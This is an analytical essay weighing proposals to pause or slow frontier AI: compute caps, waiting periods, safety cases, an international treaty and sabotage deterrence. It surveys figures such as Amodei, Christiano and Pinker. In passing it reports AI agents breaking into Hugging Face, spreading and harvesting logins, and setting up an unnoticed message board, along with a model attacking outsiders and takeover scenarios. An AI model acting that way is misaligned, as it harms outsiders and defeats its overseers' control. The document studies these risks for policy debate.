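Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, and later headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argued for a narrower halt, in which the labs would stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect the results from theft. If a lab built a superintelligence and slowed down after seeing it misbehave, today's security would not prevent a rival from stealing the model or the methods and carrying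 on. The lab would know that when deciding whether to slow down.

In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports Christiano saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought that fixing security would take months, possibly six to twelve, and admitted that few people share his view. His argument deserves more support than it has, because it does not require anyone to believe in misalignment. Someone who worries only about China should also object to American labs inventing methods that China can steal.

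### Why Amodei changed his mind, and how far

In January, Amodei wanted stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger before governments did anything drastic. His September essay gave two reasons to act. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, which he wrote was mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. The faster progress bears on whether the danger is imminent, and the break-in bears on whether it is concrete.

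Amodei also changed his mind about what people could do with extra time. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Trying to solve alignment by studying them was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models are much better subjects, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could "greatly reduce" the risk.

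Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposes a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. The first is a reason against a pause by democracies alone, but not against one that China joins and inspectors can verify. The second is a reason to keep a pause short. His case therefore depends mostly on the third, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it.

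Amodei argues that the odds of AI going wrong depend on how carefully people build the technology and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. This is a good point, and it applies to every probability in this section. But campaigners for a pause agree with it, since a pause is one way of changing the odds.

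Amodei and Lifland differ most over how long safety work will take. The United States might be able to slow down on its own and keep its lead if the work takes a year or two, but it would need China's cooperation if the work takes ten. Both figures are judgements about research that nobody has done yet, not measurements.

Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is a real commitment in principle, but outsiders cannot tell from it what result would change the company's mind.

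### Narayanan, Kapoor and the human bottleneck

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main academic alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which transformed society, rather than like a rival species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that a long causal chain separates a gain in capability from its effect on society, and that both benefits and harms arrive when people deploy a system rather than when they develop it. On this view, policymakers should worry less about the speed of development and more about what happens afterwards.

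They have since said that a discontinuity would make them reconsider. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, holds that the framework is right "unless and until" one occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. He doesn't think Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research shows that one is coming. He distinguishes handing tasks to AI from automating a whole process, and both from making faster progress. He points out that many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, and that they ship somewhat faster but still need engineers. He expects people to keep the hard-to-specify work that falls between tasks, and he welcomes this because it gives them points at which to supervise.

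Full recursive self-improvement would remove those points. Narayanan therefore calls it a more important and more practical target for regulation than compute or superintelligence. His view here is close to that of Amodei, who wants a speed limit to prevent such self-improvement.

In November the two founded a research group, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani to test repeatedly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). If reviewers begin to accept such papers, the sceptics will find that warning harder to dismiss than one of Anthropic's charts, because they designed the test themselves.

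Their thesis is weakest where it separates development from deployment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI. If that counts as a kind of deployment, then rules should cover what happens inside the labs, and the speed of development matters again.

Narayanan also objects to restriction as such. In the Asterisk debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he argued that many safety measures make society more fragile. His reasoning is that people learn to defend themselves as weak models spread, and their defences grow with the threat, but if a ban holds for years and then fails, the first dangerous model they face may be a very strong one. This is a serious argument against trying to keep all capable models from spreading. It has less force against the pause Hendrycks wants, which would leave today's models in use and give people more time to practise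 defending against them.

### The White House, Beijing and other opponents

The US administration told the Security Council that it saw no reason to pause, but it accepts some of the means of finding out whether a pause is necessary. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to his own plan for outside evaluators inside companies. He also praises the administration for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

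In September, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China was calling the proposal a "Cold War tactic". A country that is behind has reason to distrust a leading country that proposes that everyone slow down. Lifland answers that the United States should stop first, so that it gives something up by making the offer.

Other critics think the incidents have been misread. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, sees an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal as an ordinary security failure, made worse by the labs' preoccupation with a coming "machine god". Kumar (2026), in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, opposed Amodei's milder plan in TIME.

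### Pinker against Alexander

In September, the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thinks such contests reward cleverness over truth, and said he would prefer bets on predictions that people can check. He accepts that AI has real dangers but calls most extinction scenarios "preposterous".

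He first argues that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He thinks people who fear superintelligence instead treat intelligence as a quantity of power that increases from animals through clever humans to an all-knowing machine.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that he needs no theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and at some point the models will surpass us. He also reviewed Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing at simple sums, and in 2023 he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". Models that are better at one mental skill also tend to be better at the rest, as with people and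 even rats, which counts against the view that intelligence is a collection of unrelated skills.

Alexander clearly wins on capability, but his reply does not refute the second half of Pinker's argument, which is about experiment. Mathematics can be done entirely in a data centre, but designing a new weapon or planning to seize a power grid requires finding out how real materials and people behave. If AI needs years of such trials, people will see its mistakes and have time to respond. Christiano denies that AI will need them. He told Patel that humans could still have very little chance of controlling a system trained entirely inside a data centre. This disagreement is about facts, and it matters far more to the case for a pause than the meaning of "intelligence" does.

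In November, Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* It opens with the darker ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write. In that ending, an AI that had seemed safe covers the prairies with factories and then, in mid-2030, kills nearly everyone with a dozen biological weapons. Each detail makes the story easier to mock and less likely to come true, but that is a poor guide to the overall risk. The chance that a particular lamp will fall on a particular curtain and burn down a house is tiny, but people still buy insurance.

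Alexander and Pinker may be closer on policy than their tone suggests. In the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) observes that both consider AI dangerous and want it regulated, and that neither wants it banned. She also quotes Pinker dismissing Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points".

### Doubting the timetable and still worrying

The philosopher Dan Williams tries to hold a position between the camps, which he calls responsible scepticism. His starting principle is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Few claims are more extraordinary than the prediction that AI will bring about the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years. But he does not say that AI progress is about to stall, and he concedes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive.

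Williams concludes from this, as many sceptics do not, that if the people he affectionately calls crazy might be right, that possibility "should weigh heavily" in what society decides. A sceptic who gives rapid self-improvement a 10% chance should not plan as if the chance were zero. Williams does not go on to argue for or against a pause, but his reasoning does mean that doubt about the timetable cannot justify a failure to prepare.

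### What Christiano's warning is worth

Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By takeover he means a loss of control in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and a president who wanted to stop them would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He also thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

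A week later he told Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. The figures are consistent, since a 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year if the danger is spread evenly. He also thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace.

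Christiano's warning is relevant even to a reader who heavily discounts his judgement. A reader who gives him only one chance in ten of being right, and otherwise assumes there is no danger, should still put the risk for the year at 1%. In the earlier worked example, a year-long national pause had to cut the risk of everyone's death by about 0.12 percentage points, which is roughly an eighth of this 1%. If a takeover would kill only half the population, the pause would need to remove a quarter of the risk. The reader can reasonably doubt that a year's pause would achieve either reduction.

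The usual reason to discount warnings about AI is company interest, since talk of danger can advertise a product or invite rules that shut out smaller competitors. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) makes a good case against this suspicion. Amodei was already debating the risk of extinction with Yudkowsky in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Hinton left Google to warn about AI. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major conferences, mostly academics without company ties, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. In the same survey, 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

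People who play down AI risk can also have a stake in the debate. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the claim that safety fears are a paid campaign, and that the White House has listened. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is not worried about extinction and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

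Self-interest may affect which remedy people propose more than whether they warn of danger. Amodei says the danger is grave and the answer is pacing, which would let his company go on releasing better models. This does not make him wrong, but it is a reason to check his case for rejecting a pause more carefully than his description of the risk. Christiano, by contrast, sits on the board of the foundation behind OpenAI and wants OpenAI to stop part of its research, although he says he speaks only for himself.

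Selection bias is a bigger problem than self-interest. People who fear AI are more likely to make a career of AI safety, so a poll of safety researchers partly reflects who chose the field. Amodei's fears go back far enough to clear him of inventing them for profit, but that also means he had them long before there was a dangerous model to examine. The conference survey is less affected by this bias, though worried researchers may be more willing to answer a long questionnaire about the end of humanity.

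For that reason, changes of mind are better evidence than opinions. Amodei's change between January and September is informative because he had already said what he was waiting for. Christiano's is evidence mainly about timing. Alexander quotes him as once saying that there was a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reached human level. Christiano has not become more pessimistic about that period, but he now expects human-level AI much sooner.

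The November changes of mind also rest partly on the same evidence. The AI Futures Project based its new forecast on METR's report about Anthropic, and Christiano cited the same report, along with hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Forecasters who become alarmed after reading the same report don't provide independent evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks some people overreacted and others were only catching up with what the companies had been saying for months. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%.

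### Good forecasts of the wrong thing

The worried camp has a better record on capabilities than most of its critics. In October, Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate on other subjects, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

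Williams cites an older example from a 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

However, the boldest forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the pace they expected, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. The group also found in November that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two findings are compatible because they measure different things, but it would be unwise to rely on the November finding alone.

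A forecaster can also be right about AI's capabilities but wrong about their consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor call Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the next five years "eerily accurate" about the technology. They add that it got the direction of the social effects wrong, and that Kokotajlo conceded this. Many people expected AI to disrupt elections, for example, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that this had not happened. Hardly anyone predicted that some users would develop delusions after long conversations with flattering chatbots.

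A forecast of catastrophe also depends on what goals a capable system would have, whether anybody would notice the danger in time, and how well people would fight back. Nobody has a track record of judging these things. So a forecaster who was right about the Olympiad has earned some trust on when powerful AI will arrive, but much less on whether we will survive it.

### Eight weeks of trying to agree

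The Forecasting Research Institute directly studied why people disagree about AI risk. In April and May 2023 it brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not, and it published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were specialists recommended by the study's funder and by people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

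They predicted the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100.

| | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of AI that beats people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Date at which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
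| Chance of some very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The third row matters for the dispute about track records. The sceptics already put the chance of powerful AI this century at 90%. Raising that to 100% and changing nothing else would move their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. So showing that superforecasters underestimated AI isn't enough to justify throwing out their low estimates of extinction, because those estimates depended on what they thought would happen after powerful AI arrived.

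Their errors about speed still matter. Someone who expects people to remain in charge until 2450 is counting on having centuries to adapt. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, that person has little reason left to be calm, even if the 90% was correct.

The organisers also asked which events before 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best questions was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the organisers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the sceptics and the worried group by about 1.2 percentage points, or 5%. The sceptics were otherwise most interested in lethal new technologies and in AI visibly seeking power, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research. Neither group expected to learn much from economic effects or most gains in capability.

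The events of 2026 partly answer the METR question. The agents at Hugging Face spread and collected logins, but did not resist being locked out. This gives some support to people who predicted "yes" in 2023, but does not prove them right. The mathematical successes since then have settled many bets, but both groups had thought that such events would not matter much.

The study was small, and its participants met before any of this happened. Even so, its results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that one more incident will produce agreement. The groups' views were closest on the next thousand years and furthest apart on the next few decades, which is when an emergency measure has to be decided.

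### What each side is waiting for

Some of the disputes could become clearer within a year or two. STABL's tests should show whether agents can do research that experts respect. Anthropic's figures may show whether people are still needed between tasks. An American offer to negotiate would reveal something about China's intentions. How long alignment will take is harder to observe, and it may be the most important question because it divides people who want to slow down for a year from those who want to stop for ten.

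An asterisk in the last column of the table marks a condition that the holder has named. The other conditions are inferences from the holder's arguments.

| Who | Verdict | Premise it rests on | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland) | Pause now, then negotiate with China | Making superintelligence safe will take many years | Talks fail and China is set on racing; or people know with high confidence how to build it safely* |
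| Hendrycks | Pause the biggest training runs indefinitely | Companies have blocked every milder rule | Companies accept strict rules that bind them |
| MIRI | Halt worldwide | Nobody survives the first serious failure | A method of alignment that experts trust to work first time |
| Christiano | Stop improving training algorithms | Thieves could take the results, so no lab could safely slow down later | Labs become secure enough to prevent theft* |
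| Amodei | Slow down, but do not stop | Careful builders can make AI safe, given a year or two more | Anthropic comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely* |
| Williams | Doubt the timetable, but plan for it | Extraordinary claims are usually wrong, though this one might not be | AI research speeds up sharply with few people involved |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Build up society's defences and watch for self-improvement | Human institutions limit how fast AI can change the world | A discontinuity, such as full recursive self-improvement* |
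| Pinker | Treat AI as an ordinary safety problem | Intelligence is limited by what a system can learn from experiment | AI masters a dangerous real-world skill without trials that people can see |
| US administration | No pause and no new global governance | Worries about control do not justify either | Serious harm to Americans, or a deal with China that inspectors can verify |

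## Choosing a measure that fits the danger

Several other measures fall between the slowdown that Amodei wants and the worldwide halt that MIRI wants, and the time they would gain ranges from days to decades. The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time the milder ones would gain. The first three rows below come from Lifland, and the last is a rougher estimate from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

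| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to the first milestone; 3.5 to 5 months to the second |
| Limit capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

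### Six weeks that buy three days

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has postponed this stage for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The postponement slows the company's overall progress by much less than that, because its other research continues. Staff and existing models go on testing algorithms, preparing data and improving the later stages of training, so the run will start with better methods and data than it would have had in November.

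Lifland's group thinks its figure is slightly too low. Even so, a company that wants to slow down has to slow its research as well as its largest training run. The delay has almost no downside for the public, so justifying it takes almost no evidence, but it is a weak response to an emergency.

### Waiting before AI helps to build AI

A waiting period restricts the research itself. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let an agency extend that period substantially.

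Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the Project's model through to superintelligence and found that a 14-day wait would postpone it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They say the measure achieves so little because researchers carry on during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

The effect grows as progress speeds up. If capability doubles every four months, a 60-day-old model is about 71% as capable as the newest one. If it doubles every month, the older model is only about a quarter as capable. A waiting period therefore slows progress only a little today but would slow it more during an intelligence explosion, which fits the longer delays to the later milestones.

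In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point of no return. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days, even if research stopped completely during every wait. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85.

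The wait also gives a developer time to find a fault before the model can sabotage research or pass the fault on to its successor. Fourteen days is short for that too. OpenAI took 11 days to notice its agents' new message board in July, and Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested a wait of perhaps nine months.

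The burden falls mainly on the developer, since customers can use the new model straight away. Evidence that AI already does a substantial part of AI research is enough to justify a burden of that size, and Anthropic's own figures provide that evidence.

### Capping the compute used for research

A cap works immediately because it limits everything in AI research that needs chips: experiments, training runs and the AI agents that do research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, 19% on customers and 4% on other research, such as safety. After the company reallocates its compute under the cap, capabilities research gets 19%, customers get 51% and other research gets 11%. Customers would have far more computing power, but they would wait longer for better models.

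To enforce the cap, the company would log every job on its chips and sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. An outside auditor would check the totals. Sorting is the hard part because some work improves both safety and capabilities. Larsen and Dean would count all such work as capabilities research, which closes a loophole but discourages some useful safety work. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a waiting period needs the same records, because a company could otherwise run the forbidden model on chips that nobody checks.

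Caps may still leave a lot of progress untouched. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute researchers had needed to develop 36 improvements used in two leading models, and was doubtful about what compute caps could achieve alone. But people developed those improvements, and a cap that also limits AI agents should have more effect as agents take over more of the work.

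How the company uses the freed compute may matter as much as the cap. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a lab that can take extra compute for safety research either from its customers or from its capabilities research. In the model, taking it from customers and using it early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

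This is a problem for Larsen and Dean. In their example, customers gain 32 percentage points of the company's compute and other research gains only 7. On Gan's figures, a lab could get most of the benefit without slowing down. That conclusion assumes that more compute reliably produces more knowledge about safety, but extra chips won't replace the time if safety research needs years of human thought.

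A California bill introduced on 8 December combines a cap with a waiting period, both starting in April 2027. It does not yet specify the level of the cap or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but warn that it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company could do its research with a new, smaller model that is better than the older, larger ones the law would let it use.

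### How far to trust the numbers

Each modelled delay is the middle of a wide range of possible outcomes. The figures for 60 to 90 days also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Gould and Bostock's results come from the same model as these delays, so they are not an independent check.

The measures would rank differently under a model with different assumptions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that new algorithms come from experiments and that the number of experiments depends on compute. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The model does not include AI researchers as a separate source of progress, so a waiting period would have no effect in it.

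It is therefore unwise to plan around 2 months rather than 1 or 4. The result for Anthropic's six-week delay is more reliable because it follows from the research continuing.

### Slow down now, or stop when a model looks dangerous?

Amodei sees less promise in compute caps than the Project does. He would rather block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a halt would usually depend on a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company has to stop until it has answered their objections.

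Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Westover adds that a promise to stop later does less to persuade a rival country than a slowdown now that requires sacrifice.

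A cap, by contrast, slows harmless and dangerous work alike, and a company well within it could still train a model that escapes. Somebody therefore has to examine individual models, whatever the cap is.

The two measures work better together. If a cap halved the rate of progress, the earlier trigger could rise from one eighth of the dangerous level to about 35% of it, much closer to the point where auditors would have something definite to find.

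The dispute is also narrower than it looks. In August, Lifland and colleagues themselves described a ceiling on risk, enforced by outside assessors, as the best system in the long run. Their example was a 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that ceiling would run a risk of about 11% a year, which is more than the median AI researcher's estimate of the total risk from AI in the surveys. A ceiling that high would be hard to defend in public, and assessors could hardly tell 1% from 0.1%.

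The remaining disagreement is about order, and evidence from 2026 supports the Project's position. Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation of why Claude attacked outsiders, even though it had complete transcripts of the attacks. Assessors who struggle to explain a model's past actions are not ready to certify how it will behave.

### A pause in one country

The simplest strong measure is a national pause. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the US government could require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Auditors could check this without sorting one kind of research from another. They see the pause as a stopgap, to end once the government has a cap or a waiting period ready.

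The policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks a pause would probably be a blunder, because the country might resume later in a worse position. But in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), he complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. A pause at least has a clear meaning. In the earlier worked example, a one-year pause is justified if it cuts the risk by about 0.12 percentage points.

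### The treaty that MIRI researchers drafted

A full international halt needs many more rules and institutions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft agreement, led by the United States and China and open to every other state. The draft has four main parts.

The first would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would require approval and monitoring for anything above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, and inspectors could authorise special runs, for example in medicine.

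Chip monitoring makes those limits enforceable. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that inspectors can visit. Intelligence agencies and police would search for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory. At half their top speed, 16 H100s need about four years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, so a group small enough to escape monitoring could not easily break the limit.

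That protection would weaken over time without limits on research, because training a model of a given ability takes less and less computation. Scher and colleagues assume that training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, after two years the same 16 chips could take about five months to train a model as good as one that requires 10²⁴ operations today. The draft therefore bans research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much more efficient to train. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, and that officials could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers.

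Under the treaty described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), enforcement starts with sanctions and visa bans. If those fail, or in an emergency, states may use cyberattacks or military force against a facility that is developing superintelligence. They must do as little harm to others as possible, give their reasons publicly, and end the attack once the activity stops. A council, made up at first of the United States and China, would review whether each attack was necessary and proportionate. But the council decides unanimously, so the two countries best able to break the treaty could apparently each block a finding against themselves.

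Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would have large drawbacks. People would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and investors would lose money. The halt might last decades. If every year of a 20-year halt were as harmful as the year in the worked example, counting the lost medicine, the halt would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 2.3 percentage points to be justified. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could accept the halt if the treaty removed a quarter of that risk, but for someone who puts it at 1%, even removing all of it would not be enough. The medicine lost each year would probably grow as the halt went on, which would raise the required reduction.

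The draft may also be out of date, because Scher and colleagues meant it to take effect before anyone had trained an AI that can do much of the work of AI research. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research, so a treaty signed now would probably have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Some strategists think fear of sabotage could hold states back without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, by anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on its data centres. Since every state knows this, none should try. Hendrycks and his colleagues think the AI powers are already in this position, because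 AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds other forms of sabotage, including secretly corrupting a rival's model and destroying the factories and suppliers behind its chips.

Nuclear deterrence works partly because states can detect a missile launch. An intelligence explosion could start inside an existing data centre with no outside sign. METR needed inside access to measure the acceleration at Anthropic. A rival government without that access might strike over a false alarm, or fail to strike when the danger was real. Deterrence also guards against one state's ambition, so it would not help if every state wrongly believed that its own AI was safe.

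The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* tries to solve the first problem with openness. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that makes all AI research public. Each side could still destroy the other's computing power, but it would know what the other was doing. That is safer than threatening each other without that knowledge, although publishing everything would also help any group outside the deal.

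Only specific evidence that a rival was about to build something catastrophic, and that nothing milder would stop it, could justify an actual strike. The Caroline test sets a similar standard for war, and a strike on a nuclear-armed country would be an act of war.

### Would China pull ahead?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but the rest of the world did not, the next country would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. The two-month delay from a 60- to 90-day wait would use up a third of a six-month lead. The one-year delay from a compute cap would erase that lead and put the Chinese company about six months ahead, if Chinese progress continued at the same speed.

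Slowing AI development in the United States probably would not let China take the lead. Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones and can copy or steal American methods, so slower American progress would leave them less to learn from. Better security would do more than speed to protect the American lead, which is worth little if others can quickly steal the methods behind it.

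Avi Parrack, of the research group Forethought, thinks the more important American advantage is in chips. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts that advantage at about nine to one between the two countries, and about 3.5 to one between a leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart. At equal capability, the American lab's research might go 1.9 times as fast. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety and catch up later. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

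This argument supports a mild cap better than a strict one. Suppose the American lab and its Chinese counterpart both start by using 64% of their compute for capabilities research, as in Larsen and Dean's example. A 15% cap on the American lab would leave it with only about 0.8 times as much research compute as the Chinese one. For it to keep twice as much, one of the levels Parrack suggests, the cap would have to be about 37%. The American advantage would also shrink if export controls failed or if China pooled its chips in a single project.

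An agreement would remove most of the objection, and the two governments have at least begun to talk. They set up a hotline for AI incidents in September. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but he gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". None of this gives inspectors anything to verify. For now, the United States can reasonably impose a waiting period alone, and perhaps a mild cap, but a strict cap or a long pause requires China to take part.

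### Does enforcement need a surveillance state?

Max Hodak's phrase "an exhaustive surveillance state" fits some of these measures much better than others. Auditors would enforce a waiting period or a cap by monitoring a few companies' computers. The treaty's chip rules would extend to any laboratory or firm with half a million dollars' worth of chips, but not to people's homes.

Other proposals would build the limit into the hardware, though the technology is not ready to deploy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that block training beyond a set amount or stop working without a renewed licence. Officials would need to watch people less, but whoever issued the licences would have great power over everyone else's computing.

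The treaty's limits on research are the strongest support for Hodak's objection. They would make some ideas illegal to work on or share, and officials would have to ask scientists what they were thinking about. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict nuclear research, and that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling a superintelligence. This reply should persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is close, but it is weaker for others because the treaty would certainly reduce freedom, while the tyranny it is meant to prevent may never come.

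Still, the research limits are meant to spare governments from having to police home computers later. Scher and colleagues say such policing would be wrong even if it were possible.

### Would progress jump when the limits ended?

Critics of a pause warn of an overhang, a stock of unused chips or methods that lets progress speed up suddenly as soon as the restriction ends. If a company under a 15% cap went back to spending 64% of its compute on capabilities research, its research compute would immediately more than quadruple.

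AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* names two conditions for such a jump. First, the restriction has to end suddenly, or someone has to evade it. Second, progress has to be able to catch up most of the way to where it would have been without the restriction. Governments have some control over the first condition, since they can raise a cap by a few percentage points at a time, but they have less control over a company that breaks the rules.

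Almost every way of slowing AI builds up some kind of overhang, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) concede in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Caps leave companies with chips they could switch back to research, and waiting periods leave them with better models than they are allowed to use. OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity would let companies keep discovering training methods they could not yet apply, and those methods could leak or be stolen. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs what the earlier delay gained.

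Whether an early pause is worth losing time later depends on when time is most useful. If researchers learn most from systems close to the dangerous level, as Bostrom expects, gaining a year now would not make up for losing six months then. If time is mainly needed to secure the labs and negotiate with China, a year now could be worth more. The objection is therefore strong against a pause that expires on a set date, but much weaker against a limit that officials lift in steps.

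### Would people waste the time?

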